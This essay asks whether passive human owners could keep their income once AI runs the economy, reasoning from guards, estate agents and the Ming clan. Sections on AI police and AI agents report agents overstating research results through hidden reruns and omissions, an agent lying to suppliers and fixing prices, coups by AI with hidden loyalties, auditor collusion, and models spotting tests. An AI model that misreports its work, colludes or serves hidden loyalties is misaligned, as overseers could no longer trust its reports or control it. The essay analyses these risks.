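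If AI systems had goals and holdings of their own, they would resemble the foreign workers of the Gulf, who do most of the work but have no vote and no share of the oil. Gulf citizens can maintain that arrangement because the state can deport foreigners, many of them plan to take their savings home, and citizens and their allies control the weapons. AI systems would have no home country to return to, and they would run the police and the army. Human citizens would keep their income only as long as the AI systems chose not to end the arrangement.

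## Soldiers and police who guarded wealth they did not own

Gulf citizens and their allies control the weapons that protect their income, but most rentiers in history carried no weapons and relied on enforcers such as soldiers and police. Enforcers can fail an owner by taking the wealth themselves or by standing aside while somebody else takes it.

Suppose a lord has an income of 1,000,000 silver coins a year and pays each of his 100 guards 2,000. If the guards killed him and shared his income equally, each would get 10,000, five times his pay. But a guard who attacked alone would have to fight the other 99, so he will wait until he expects enough of them to join him. The lord can survive even when every guard would gain from killing him, as long as they cannot agree to act together.

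Owners have tried to stop guards from wanting to rebel or from agreeing with one another to do it. Regular pay makes the job worth keeping, and a grant of land gives a guard something to lose. Some rulers hired their own relatives, while others bought foreigners who had no relatives nearby to compete for their loyalty. Rival units can watch each other, and fear of punishment makes it risky even to mention rebellion to a comrade.

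A second force also helps protect property when the first refuses to. In September 1919, 1,117 of Boston's 1,544 police officers went on strike over pay and the right to join a union. Crowds looted shops until the mayor and the governor called in several thousand militiamen. The city then dismissed the strikers and offered their replacements better pay. Shopkeepers lost some stock but kept their shops because the militia had no dispute with the people who paid it.

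### The Turkish guards of the Abbasid caliphs

The Abbasid caliphs ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq. They governed, so they were not pure rentiers, but like rentiers they depended on armed men for their income. From about 815 the future caliph al-Mu'tasim bought Turkish slaves from Central Asia and made them into an army. The soldiers had no family or allies in Baghdad and clashed with its inhabitants so often that in 836 he moved the capital upriver to Samarra. There he housed the Turks apart from everyone else and gave their officers palaces and estates.

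Al-Mu'tasim may have separated the soldiers for his own safety, but living together made it easier for them to act together. *The History of al-Tabari* reports that a later caliph, al-Mutawakkil, had a Turkish commander arrested in Baghdad because the man's troops would have prevented it in Samarra. Al-Tabari was about 22 when al-Mutawakkil died, and he collected accounts from people who had been in the palace, including a singer and a slave.

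Al-Mutawakkil tried to escape the soldiers' influence by moving to Damascus in 858, but he soon returned, partly because they had mutinied over pay. He also habitually confiscated his officials' property. In October 861 he ordered the seizure of estates belonging to Wasif, a leading Turkish general, to give to his favourite, al-Fath ibn Khaqan, and Wasif found out. According to one of al-Tabari's informants, the caliph also planned to have Wasif, other commanders and his own son al-Muntasir, whom he had been humiliating in front of guests, killed on 12 December. Al-Mutawakkil's killers had an interest in spreading that story, so it may be false, but the order to seize the estates had already given Wasif a motive.

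On the night of 10 December, a general called Bugha the Younger sent the caliph's drinking companions to their rooms and locked every door except the one to the river. Armed men came in through it. When al-Mutawakkil asked what was happening, Bugha answered that these were "the men of the patrol". They killed the caliph and al-Fath, who had tried to shield him. In one of al-Tabari's reports, a Turkish woman had sent a warning, but al-Fath and the vizier kept it from al-Mutawakkil because they didn't want to spoil his day and were sure that nobody would dare to attack him.

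Al-Mutawakkil's predecessors had given the generals a stake in the existing order, and he had shown them that he could take it away. Wasif had more to lose by rebellion than any ordinary soldier, but this was no longer a reason to stay loyal once he was going to lose it whether he rebelled or not.

The soldiers kept the caliphate because they needed a caliph to authorise their pay, and they installed one after another. Al-Muntasir died after six months, possibly of poison. Al-Musta'in lost a civil war between two groups of troops, and his successor, al-Mu'tazz, had him killed in 866. Al-Mu'tazz ran out of money, and the troops deposed him in 869 and mistreated him until he died. They killed the next caliph, al-Muhtadi, in 870.

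The generals gained little from this. War cut off tax revenue from the provinces, and the bonus that soldiers received when a caliph took office fell from ten months' pay to two. Soldiers demanding their wages killed Wasif in 867, and al-Tabari, in *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate*, records the killing of Bugha in 868. Ordinary soldiers later rose against their commanders as well as the court. The generals had taken over the caliph's income, but they now depended, as he had, on armed men who wanted a larger share.

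### The Mamluks and their master's heir

In Egypt the guards replaced the ruling Ayyubid dynasty, the family of Saladin. One of its members, al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan in 1240, had bought many mamluks, slave soldiers who were mostly Kipchak Turks. They trained in barracks, converted to Islam and were then freed. Having grown up without parents, they saw their master as a father and each other as brothers. Al-Salih took land grants from his predecessors' officers and gave them to his own mamluks.

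The mamluks did not extend this loyalty to al-Salih's heir, Turanshah. Al-Salih died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his mamluks beat the crusaders at Mansura in February 1250, before Turanshah had arrived. Turanshah then gave important posts to followers he had brought with him. On 2 May a group of his father's officers murdered him.

Much of the army still believed that only an Ayyubid could be sultan. The officers first enthroned al-Salih's widow, and then a mamluk named Aybak had to share the title with an Ayyubid child. Assassins killed Aybak in 1257 and Qutuz, another mamluk sultan, in 1260, but the mamluks kept Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes describes how they held most of the arable land as a group and gave individuals temporary grants that the state could take back. The soldiers who enforced property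 rights now held the land themselves, so they had no separate class of great landlords to protect or rob.

In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) found that Europe's Christian kings and Muslim sultans had reigns of similar length in the eighth century, but that the kings later came to last longer. They attribute this to feudalism. Kings relied on landowners for soldiers, and those landowners could resist a king who abused them, so kings had to accept limits. Sultans who imported slave soldiers had less need to bargain with local landowners.

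The two regions also differed in wealth, religion and rules of succession, so the comparison cannot prove that armies made the difference. In any case, the feudal solution worked by giving the land to people who fought, so it offers little to someone who owns shares and commands nobody.

### French and Swiss guards in Paris

The French Guards, a royal regiment of about 3,600 men stationed in Paris, changed sides within eleven weeks in 1789. On 28 April they fired on a crowd that had sacked the house of Jean-Baptiste Réveillon, a wallpaper manufacturer, and killed at least 25 people. On 14 July about sixty of them brought cannon to help another crowd capture the Bastille.

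Many of the guards had wives in Paris or worked at a trade there when off duty. They resented a strict new colonel, and civilians had spent weeks buying them drinks and talking politics with them. In June some refused to go on duty. Their officers jailed the ringleaders, and a crowd freed them. After most of the regiment had joined the revolt, the king's commanders doubted that their other troops would obey, and Louis XVI withdrew those troops from around Paris. When nobles gave up their feudal dues three weeks later, they had no reliable army to protect their country houses.

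The king's Swiss Guards lived in the same city and served the same master as his French troops, but they remained loyal from the regiment's creation in 1616 until its destruction in 1792. When an armed crowd attacked the Tuileries palace on 10 August that year, most of the French defenders went home or joined the attackers. About 900 Swiss fought on until the king, who had already left, ordered them to stop. About two-thirds of them died in the fighting or the killings that followed.

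French kings often owed their Swiss troops money, so pay does not explain this loyalty. The king hired these soldiers under treaties and contracts with the governments of the Swiss cantons, and he paid the cantons yearly pensions. The cantons' leading families supplied the officers and profited from the regiments. A mutiny would therefore have deprived a soldier's home government of income and his officers of their family business. The soldiers had few relatives among the Parisians, and Swiss officers judged them under Swiss law. When another Swiss regiment mutinied over pay at Nancy in 1790, fellow Swiss sentenced more than twenty of its men to death.

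Much of the reward for Swiss loyalty was in Switzerland, where the king could not confiscate it, as al-Mutawakkil had tried to do with Wasif's estates. But the king could rely on the Swiss only because a society he did not control had its own reasons to keep them obedient. They stayed loyal, but there were too few of them to save him.

### Enforcers who never refuse an order

An AI police force would need electricity and repairs but no pay. It would have no relatives in the crowd, and nobody could win it over with drinks. If it always obeyed, owners would no longer have to fear a mutiny like the one that killed al-Mutawakkil.

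But owners would also lose the protection that comes from soldiers who can refuse. A human commander who wants to seize other people's property needs thousands of people to help, and some of them may refuse, warn the victims or change sides. The French Guards' refusal hurt many of the rentiers of 1789, but it protected the crowd that the Guards would otherwise have had to shoot. Under full automation, nearly everyone would be a rentier and the main threat could come from whoever gave the orders, so ordinary owners would be in the position of the crowd.

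Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this concern to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are most worried about systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier can, letting outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and sharing access among several institutions.

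Rivalry between units would also work differently with AI guards. A hundred human guards find it hard to agree on a rebellion, but a hundred copies of one AI system would probably respond to the same situation in much the same way, so almost none or almost all would rebel. A government could reduce this risk by buying its AI police from several companies, as long as the systems did not share a flaw or learn to cooperate.

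A guard that went wrong would be even harder to correct in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers superintelligent surveillance for settlements so far apart that neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest. Later punishment could hardly deter anyone at that distance, but nobody could quickly replace a disloyal watchman either.

### Would AI systems uphold existing law?

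Some people expect today's shares in AI companies to buy whole galaxies one day. Simon Lermen calls this a failure of imagination in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026). Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold only because someone with enough power backs them. Lermen asks whether a chief executive whose AI obeyed him personally would step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. Lermen adds that even an AI that respected contracts could persuade people to sign their property away.

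In a reply to Lermen, the essayist Scott Alexander argued that property could survive. Companies train their AI systems to follow a specification, a document describing how the systems should behave. Alexander expects future specifications to require AI systems to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, much as a good remote worker would be instructed to do. He thought that if superintelligent systems followed these instructions in the intended spirit, existing property law would carry over, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. He also thought that nobody would get anything if training failed.

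Another commenter objected that AI systems cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed their instructions. Someone else replied that developers had accidentally rewarded this cheating, and that the systems generally follow the specification elsewhere. Alexander conceded that no current method works in every situation, but argued that if humanity survives, somebody will have found one that does, and it may well be this one. That is a fair reason to plan for such a future, but it doesn't show that it is likely.

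A longer comment pointed out that OpenAI's specification tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example through vigilantism. An assistant that followed this rule might not stop someone from robbing an owner, even though it would not rob the owner itself. AI police would need quite different instructions, and an assistant's good behaviour is only weak evidence of how well AI police would follow theirs.

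Lermen's critics and supporters also disagreed about whether a few people could rewrite the instructions. Alexander thought a chief executive who wanted personal control would have to replace the staff responsible for the systems' behaviour with equally skilled loyalists. The loyalists would then have to retrain every important model, probably over several months, without anyone alerting the government. Rival companies and countries could still intervene unless the company was far ahead. One commenter answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. Alexander replied that Stalin could have his critics killed. Another commenter thought it more plausible that a whole company would turn its AI against everybody else.

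Alexander is probably right that such a plot would be hard today, but most of the obstacles are people who might resign, ask questions or inform the authorities. Under full automation, AI systems would train their own successors, and there would be no human staff to do any of this. Preventing such a plot would then depend on earlier systems refusing to build disloyal ones.

Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) considers whether an AI should obey its maker or the government when the two conflict. Governments could settle this early, and Alexander suggests that a polite letter from the White House might be enough to get companies to choose the government. That would protect owners from a company but not from the government. The essay also describes a world in which several companies, or many smaller institutions, have powerful AI and none can assemble a coalition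 strong enough to overthrow the state. This resembles the old practice of rulers who kept rival regiments, and it would fail if one company or institution moved far ahead or the strongest ones joined forces.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, is more pessimistic. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, warned that the human share of useful capacity for violence would fall to zero, and that humans would lose control of the state with it. Mowshowitz agrees, and expects AI systems to take control by default. If a small group of people controlled the AI systems instead, they would probably share some of the wealth but keep the power.

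Under full automation, enforcers would protect human incomes only if they refused illegal orders to seize property, and if neither their commanders nor the AI systems that trained their successors could remove that refusal. Even then, if those in control first changed the law, law-abiding enforcers would help them end payments to owners.

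## Absentee owners and the agents who took their income

Soldiers and police can keep robbers off an estate, but an owner who lives elsewhere or doesn't understand the business still has to rely on an agent to report how much it earned. This is a principal–agent problem, in which the owner is the principal.

Suppose an estate produces goods worth £1,000 a year. The agent ships £700 worth through a port whose records the owner can check, and sells the other £300 locally. He reports local sales of £200 and keeps £100. If he earns a 5 percent commission on reported sales, he loses £5 in commission by underreporting, for a net gain of £95.

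The owner could make the agent deposit a bond, which he would lose, along with the stolen money, if an inspection exposed him. If inspections expose half of such thefts, a £100 bond is enough to make stealing unprofitable on average. If they expose only one in twenty, the bond has to exceed £1,805, because the agent has nineteen chances of gaining £95 for every chance of losing the bond. Few agents could deposit almost two years' output. The less an owner understands, the larger the penalty has to be, until no agent could pay it.

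### Jamaican attorneys

By the early nineteenth century, many owners of Jamaican sugar plantations lived in Britain. An attorney, a manager with legal power to act for the owner, ran the estate, and overseers directed the enslaved people who did the work. In the parish of St James in 1817, attorneys registered 50 of the 77 largest holdings of enslaved people, and owners registered 14.

Attorneys grew rich on fees of 5 or 6 percent of the crop's sale price, according to *Jamaica’s Plantocracy* (2020). A fee on sales rewards output regardless of cost. An attorney who spent £1,000 of the owner's money to raise sales by £500 would earn £25 or £30 more, while the owner lost over £500.

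Managers also had businesses of their own. *The Glasgow Sugar Aristocracy* quotes a 1791 letter from James Smith, an overseer who earned about £85 sterling a year. He had bought three enslaved people to hire out and expected this to let him save the equivalent of his salary every year.

The accounts that attorneys sent home mixed facts an owner could check with facts he couldn't. Wood's *The Letters of Simon Taylor of Jamaica to Chaloner Arcedekne, 1765-1775* prints one attorney's reports to the owner of the Golden Grove plantation, who lived in Suffolk. Taylor sent the weights of each sugar shipment to a London merchant house, which could compare them with what arrived. In April 1765 he also reported that a flood had carried away five bridges and drowned livestock, and that he was hiring extra enslaved workers on the advice of the overseer, John Kelly. Kelly himself owned a gang of workers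 for hire, so he may have profited from the advice. Taylor promised to take as much care of Arcedekne's interests "as my own", but Arcedekne couldn't check from Suffolk how many animals had drowned or whether the estate needed more workers.

*‘The Curse of the Caribbean’?* (Smith and Forster, 2018) describes how Barry Higman's 2005 study of two Jamaican estates challenged the view, once held by many historians, that absentee ownership ruined Caribbean estates. Higman found that attorneys managed well from the owner's point of view, partly to protect their professional reputations. They forced more work out of enslaved people and, in Higman's words, "squeezed the maximum possible product from the system". Jamaican estates that attorneys ran in 1832 were also less likely to have closed by 1847, although Higman noted that they occupied the best land.

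For a fairer comparison, Smith and Forster collected records for 108 sugar estates in St Vincent and the Grenadines between 1814 and 1829. Estates run by agents produced about 45 hogsheads (large barrels) more sugar a year than estates run by owners. But 46 of the estates switched between the two kinds of management, and when Smith and Forster compared each estate with itself, output was about 4 hogsheads lower under agents, out of an average crop of 178. That difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a loss of about 15 hogsheads, or 8 percent.

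This is good evidence that agents did not ruin estates, but weaker evidence that they passed on the income, because an estate can be as productive under an agent as under its owner and still pay the owner much less. Smith and Forster had no figures for costs, so they could not calculate profits. Their output figures also come from declarations to the colonial authorities, and these would leave out any sugar a manager had hidden.

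### Irish middlemen and land agents

Eighteenth-century Irish landlords often avoided the work of collecting rent by letting a large area to a middleman. The lease might run until all three people named in it had died. The middleman divided the land among smaller tenants and kept the difference between their rents and the rent he paid the landlord.

Suppose a landlord let 500 acres to a middleman in 1750 at a fixed rent of 4 shillings an acre, or £100 a year. If small tenants were paying 20 shillings an acre by 1800, the middleman collected £500 a year and kept £400. He had not deceived anybody, because the landlord had given up any future increase in rent in exchange for a steady payment and no trouble, probably without guessing how large the increase would be.

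Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who toured Ireland in the 1770s, condemned middlemen as oppressors and estimated that absentee landlords took about £732,000 a year out of the country. When farm prices fell after 1815, many middlemen could not pay their own rent. As the old leases ended, landlords increasingly let land directly to small tenants and hired agents, who typically kept about 5 percent of the rent they collected. The agents passed on most of any increase in rents, but the landlord now had to bear the losses in bad years too.

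Historians have questioned whether absentees' estates were worse run than others. A. P. W. Malcomson argued in *Absenteeism in Eighteenth-Century Ireland* (1974) that critics had exaggerated the harm. Some of the greatest absentee landlords, such as the dukes of Devonshire, employed capable agents and invested in their Irish land, while a resident landlord could be deep in debt and squeeze his tenants. But great estates could afford better agents than small ones, so their record may reflect size more than absence, as the simple comparison on St Vincent did.

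### The East India Company's servants

The East India Company's shareholders in London had agents who were months away by ship and commanded an army. A junior clerk in Bengal was officially paid about £5 a year and expected to live on private trade within Asia, which the Company permitted. In 1757 the Company's troops, under Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal. Over the next eight years its officials installed and removed several of his successors and accepted gifts from them. A House of Commons committee later valued the gifts at about £2.2 million. Clive alone received more than £200,000, plus an income of about £27,000 a year.

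In 1765 the Company took over Bengal's taxes. Its shareholders expected a fortune and raised their dividend from 6 percent to 12.5 percent by 1771. But military spending used up much of the revenue, and a terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769–70. The Company's servants also paid their private profits into its Calcutta treasury in return for well over £1 million in bills that it had to honour in London. By the autumn of 1772 the Company was short of credit, had warehouses full of unsold tea, and could no longer meet its debts. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and limited its dividend to 6 percent until it repaid the loan. The servants' enrichment was only one cause of the crisis, but shareholders had voted for higher dividends without knowing how little of Bengal's revenue would reach them.

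The Regulating Act of 1773 banned Company officials from accepting gifts and banned the governor-general and council from private trade. It paid the governor-general £25,000 a year and each of the four councillors £10,000, to give them less reason to take bribes. It also set up a royal court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about Bengal. Agents who returned rich could split a large shareholding among friends, as Clive had done, to win elections and gain influence over the people who were supposed to supervise them. The Act made this harder by raising the stock needed to vote from £500 to £1,000.

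The Act worked poorly at first. The councillors fought the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and officials went on taking gifts. In 1784 Parliament put the Company's government of India under a board of ministers. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, raised salaries and enforced the ban on trade more strictly. The shareholders eventually had more honest agents, but they had lost much of their control to the government.

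The sociologist Emily Erikson argues in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014) that private trade also helped the Company, which learned from ships' captains who discovered new ports and goods while trading for themselves. An owner may therefore do better with a self-interested agent who finds new business than with an honest agent who doesn't look for it.

### The remedies and what owners had to know

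Owners tried many ways to keep agents honest, all of which required the owner, or someone the owner trusted, to understand something about the business. Several of the examples below come from Smith and Forster.

| Remedy | Example | What the owner had to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | James Adam Gordon sent a special attorney to inspect his St Vincent estate in 1824 | Whether the inspector was competent and independent |
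| Bonds | The Lascelles family required them from agents in Barbados | What counted as a breach, and how to prove it |
| Rival agents | Taylor consulted a fellow attorney before hiring workers at Golden Grove | Which account to believe if the two disagreed |
| Bonuses and profit shares | The Lascelles family offered three-year contracts with rising bonuses | How much the estate had really earned |
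| Visits | Hugh Perry Keane went to St Vincent twice after complaining of "villainous mismanagement" | What a well-run estate looked like |
| Law | Jamaica required attorneys to swear to yearly crop accounts from 1740 | That something was wrong, and which court would act |

Consulting a rival agent was less useful to an owner if the agents knew each other. *The Glasgow Sugar Aristocracy* describes a network of nineteen Jamaican attorneys around George William Hamilton. An owner who wanted a second opinion might have received it from another member of the same network.

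The law helped only people who could find out they had a case. In 1820 an executor in Jamaica took too large a fee from a planter's estate, and the heir, a Miss Oliver in Scotland, received much less than she should have. Her lawyers had to ask a merchant with Jamaican experience what the proper fee was, and he told them 6 percent. A Jamaican statute, *Trustees, Attorneys and Executors (Accounts and General)*, later capped the fees of executors and trustees at 6 percent. A clear limit is easier to enforce because an heir can check it with simple arithmetic. Even a government can be a bad trustee. The United States could not account for income it held for Native Americans.

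### Shareholders who own without controlling

Most modern company owners are absentees. The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *Absentee Ownership* (1923), applied the term to anyone who owns productive equipment without regularly using it. Veblen thought such owners contributed nothing and that their claims led managers to keep prices high by restricting output. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he argued that engineers, who understood the factories, could end absentee ownership if they stopped work together. They never did, perhaps because most had good salaries and no plan for acting together.

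In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the separation of ownership and control in the 200 largest American companies outside finance around 1930. In 44 percent of them, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth, no shareholder had a large enough stake to control the company, so the managers controlled it. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of one percent of its stock, and could sell those shares but had little hope of dismissing the managers.

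Passive shareholders did well overall, although some managers enriched themselves, as Berle and Means had feared. American shares returned between 6 and 7 percent a year after inflation over the twentieth century. George Stigler and Claire Friedland re-examined data from the 1930s in *The Literature of Economics* (1983) and found no sign that companies without a dominant shareholder paid their managers more or earned lower profits.

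One reason is that passive shareholders benefit from the work of active ones. A retired couple may know nothing about railways, but professional investors study the accounts and sell when they find something wrong, which lowers the share price. A low price can attract a buyer who takes over the company and replaces its managers. Because the couple own the same kind of share as these investors, managers cannot easily cheat the couple without cheating the investors too. This protection has worked as long as some investors understand what they own, even if most owners do not. Shareholders may still fall behind for other reasons, such as the growth of new firms in which they own nothing.

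### How AI agents have handled money and reported their work

Early tests suggested that AI agents would be poor stewards mainly because they were incompetent. *Project Vend* (2025), by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It sold goods below cost, handed out discounts and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

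Later models made money, but not always honestly. In early 2026 Andon Labs gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated vending business with $500 and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model ended the simulated year with about $8,000 on average, but it lied to suppliers, fixed prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. It did not cheat the owner, so like Higman's attorneys it served the owner loyally at other people's expense.

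An agent's reports are a better test of whether it would mislead its owner. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment at the research group Epoch AI. They asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method for AI models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best result achieved 15 percent of the gain from a method developed by humans that neither agent had seen.

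Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. The agents also presented methods they had largely taken from existing work as new. The write-ups misled mainly by omission, like a Jamaican attorney's letter, and Owen and Bye note that they were not directly untrue.

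The agents could not spend the extra credit, and Owen and Bye could not tell whether the agents had meant to cheat or were confused. An owner's loss would be the same either way. Epoch's researchers found the problem because they could read the agents' reasoning and knew of a better method. Expertise also mattered in a test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' human authors rejected both results.

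Skilled people can still judge the work AI models do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best models scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. But their ability to do so is shrinking. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities AI models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They work at METR, an organisation that specialises in evaluating AI models. An ordinary shareholder would find measuring these abilities much harder.

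### Which remedies survive when the agent knows far more

Several of the old remedies would fail if AI systems managed everything. Owners would learn little from a visit if they could not recognise good management. A bond deters only an agent that owns something it wants to keep, and, as the earlier example shows, the bond needed grows quickly as detection becomes rarer. Paying the agent a share of the profit has the same weakness as Jamaican commissions, because the agent calculates the profit.

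Without understanding the business, owners could still check whether a dividend arrived and whether a firm followed a fixed rule, such as paying out 30 percent of its sales. Checking the rule would require accurate sales figures, and a rule like this could make firms spend too little on growth. Owners could not see how much more a firm might have earned. A $25,000 dividend would look generous to a couple who didn't know that a faithful manager could have paid them $250,000.

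The most promising remedy is to have a second AI audit the AI manager, but an auditor much weaker than the manager may miss most of what matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. They assumed a skill gap equivalent to that between two chess players when one scores ten points for every one the other scores. The weaker AI succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debate, but no more than 14 percent in the other three games.

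An auditor as capable as the AI it audits would understand more, but the owner would have to trust it. The two systems might collude, as Hamilton's network of attorneys could have done. Owners could choose auditors from rival companies, as a government might with its AI police, and pay them for each fraud they prove. They could also plant a false invoice and see whether the auditor reports it. For this test, they would need to understand only the invoice. It works as long as the auditor cannot distinguish planted frauds from real ones. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading AI models could often tell when they were being tested, though less accurately than people could.

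Professional investors today protect passive shareholders by scrutinizing firms' accounts. AI systems might also protect human shareholders this way, if they owned shares in the same firms and checked the accounts to protect their own holdings. As with government bonds, this would work only if humans and AI systems held the same kind of claim.

### Would an aligned agent remove the problem?

One reply is that all these remedies are substitutes for an honest agent, which AI developers may be able to build. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably does what the people it serves intend. An aligned manager would report the whole £1,000, whether or not anyone could check. It would have no family to enrich and no gang of workers to hire out, and it would explain its decisions as far as the owner could understand them. The owner would then profit from the manager's superior knowledge.

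This reply is correct but incomplete. An owner has no reason to fear a knowledgeable agent that shares the owner's goals. Developers could also copy a trustworthy system, whereas each Jamaican owner had to find a trustworthy attorney. But owners would still need a way to know that the agent was aligned, and its own assurances could not prove this, just as Taylor's letters could not prove that he was trustworthy. Humans would have to do most of the checking while they still could, or rely on earlier systems that they had checked.

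It also matters whose intentions the agent serves. A perfectly obedient AI system might serve a company's executives, who could use it to divert income from millions of shareholders. The shareholders' principal–agent problem would then be worse, because no human accountant would be there to object. AI systems with goals and holdings of their own could be like the East India Company's servants, who ran their own trade alongside the Company's. The Company's shareholders could at least turn to Parliament, which had its own clerks, judges and soldiers. Unless human owners had already made sure that their agents were loyal to them, they would need a comparable outside authority, able to understand the accounts and independent of the systems that wrote them.

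## The share of output that passive owners take and keep

Owners with honest agents and loyal enforcers can still lose their income if they take so much of output that the people paying them want to stop. They can also keep their income while their share of total wealth shrinks, until others can ignore what they want. The imperial clan of Ming China took too much, or at least was entitled to more than the state could pay.

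### The Ming imperial clan

The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, had 26 sons and wanted the state to support all their descendants. From 1395 a prince of the first rank was due 10,000 *shi* of grain a year (a *shi* was a little over 100 litres). Younger sons received lower titles and smaller stipends than their fathers, down to the eighth rank, which paid 200 *shi*, enough to feed several dozen people. Every son of an eighth-rank clansman received the same stipend as his father, so the number of recipients could grow without limit. For most of the dynasty, clansmen could not take other work or sit the civil service exams.

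The late Ming official Xu Guangqi put the clan at 58 people under Hongwu, about 28,000 in the late 1560s and at least 80,000 in 1604. Up to the 1560s it grew by about 3.5 percent a year, doubling roughly every twenty years. The land tax, which paid the stipends, brought in slightly less grain in the 1570s than in the 1390s.

In 1562 Lin Run, a government inspector, reported that the stipends came to 8.53 million shi a year, while the provinces sent only 4 million shi of tax grain to the capital. This famous comparison exaggerates the burden, because the whole land tax was about 26 million shi, and the stipends were about a third of that. The tax probably took less than a tenth of the harvest, so the clan's claim was about 3 percent of what farmers grew.

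Even that was more than the state could pay, because each province had to support its own clansmen from the grain it kept for local use. Shanxi kept 1.52 million shi and owed 3.12 million in stipends, while Henan kept 843,000 and owed 1.92 million. Neither province could have paid half of what it owed, and both also had to feed officials and soldiers.

The court kept the stipends but paid a large part of them in paper money that had become almost worthless. In *Poverty in the Imperial Clan*, Ha (2026) studied 143 petitions for higher stipends made between 1411 and 1490. Most petitioners asked for rice instead of paper money. The court granted some of them temporary help, then banned such petitions in 1490. In 1565 it ruled that clansmen with the rank of general would receive 70 percent of their stipends in paper money.

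Lin Run wrote that the higher princes still lived well while many lower-ranking clansmen went hungry and shouted abuse at officials. Ha links this poverty to corruption, crime and attempted rebellion, and notes that the court let clansmen work and take the exams only near the end of the dynasty.

The richest princes lost their wealth when the state could no longer protect them. In 1641, during a famine, the rebel Li Zicheng attacked Luoyang, the home of the Prince of Fu, whose father had given him enormous estates. Soldiers on their way to fight the rebels complained that the prince had millions while they starved. Some defenders changed sides, and the rebels captured the city and killed the prince. The dynasty fell three years later, but wars with the Manchus, bad harvests and unpaid armies probably did more to destroy it than the princes' stipends.

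Claims do not become intolerable at any fixed percentage. In the 1820s, British bondholders kept receiving about half of their government's revenue, partly because people like them sat in Parliament. Ming clansmen had no say over taxes, and their claims grew while the revenue that funded them did not.

A dividend promised to every human descendant could fail in the same way if population grew faster than the revenue funding it. But most people who expect full automation also expect rapid growth. World output is now about $115 trillion a year. If it grew a thousandfold, paying $100,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost about 0.7 percent of it. The dividend would then be easy to afford, and the greater danger might be that the people entitled to it no longer had any influence.

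### How owners can grow richer and still fall behind

Dilution slowly reduced the share of wealth that Europe's landowners held. Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. A family that kept the same fields throughout would have ended up with a much smaller share of the country's wealth. British peers are less rich relative to everyone else than their Victorian ancestors were, even though many of them moved into other investments.

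Beren argues in a 2024 post that the same would happen to humanity through several mechanisms working together, even if humans owned all the capital at the start and every change was peaceful.

Much of the growth would come from new forms of capital, so people who own most of today's assets would not necessarily own much of what AI systems build. Landowners dominated the old economy, but the largest gains of the Industrial Revolution came from factories, railways and canals.

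Investing in everything would solve this problem but is difficult. An index fund buys shares in every large listed company, so it misses new firms until they are large. Some new firms need little outside money because they can grow by reinvesting their own profits.

Owners who control something newcomers need still cannot charge its full value unless they know what it is worth to each newcomer. A landlord could estimate a field's harvest and charge the tenant nearly all the surplus. But if an industrialist wanted the same field for a mill that would earn £1,000 a year before rent, a landlord who knew only farming might ask for £150, and the industrialist would keep £850. Beren thinks independent AI systems would gain their first capital from surplus that owners fail to capture in ways like this, and that the managers' control over owners would increase the amount owners miss.

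The leaks then compound, because newcomers invest what they have gained. The human share changes each year by roughly:

**net return − consumption − growth of total wealth**

The net return is what owners earn on their wealth after fees, taxes and anything that managers and founders keep. Consumption is the percentage of their wealth that they spend. Suppose total wealth grows by 20 percent a year, and human owners earn a net return of 18 percent and consume 1 percent. Their wealth grows by 17 percent a year, but their share of the total falls by 3 percent a year and halves in about 23 years (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.03). By then their wealth has grown about 50-fold, while total wealth has grown about 100-fold. After a century, their share is about 5 percent of what it was at the start.

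These figures assume that growth compounds continuously. If it compounded once a year, the share would take about 27 years to halve. The size of the leak matters much more, as the following cases show. In all of them, total wealth grows by 20 percent a year.

| Case | Net return | Consumption | Yearly change in share | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers take half of the owners' gains | 10% | 1% | −11% | 6 years |
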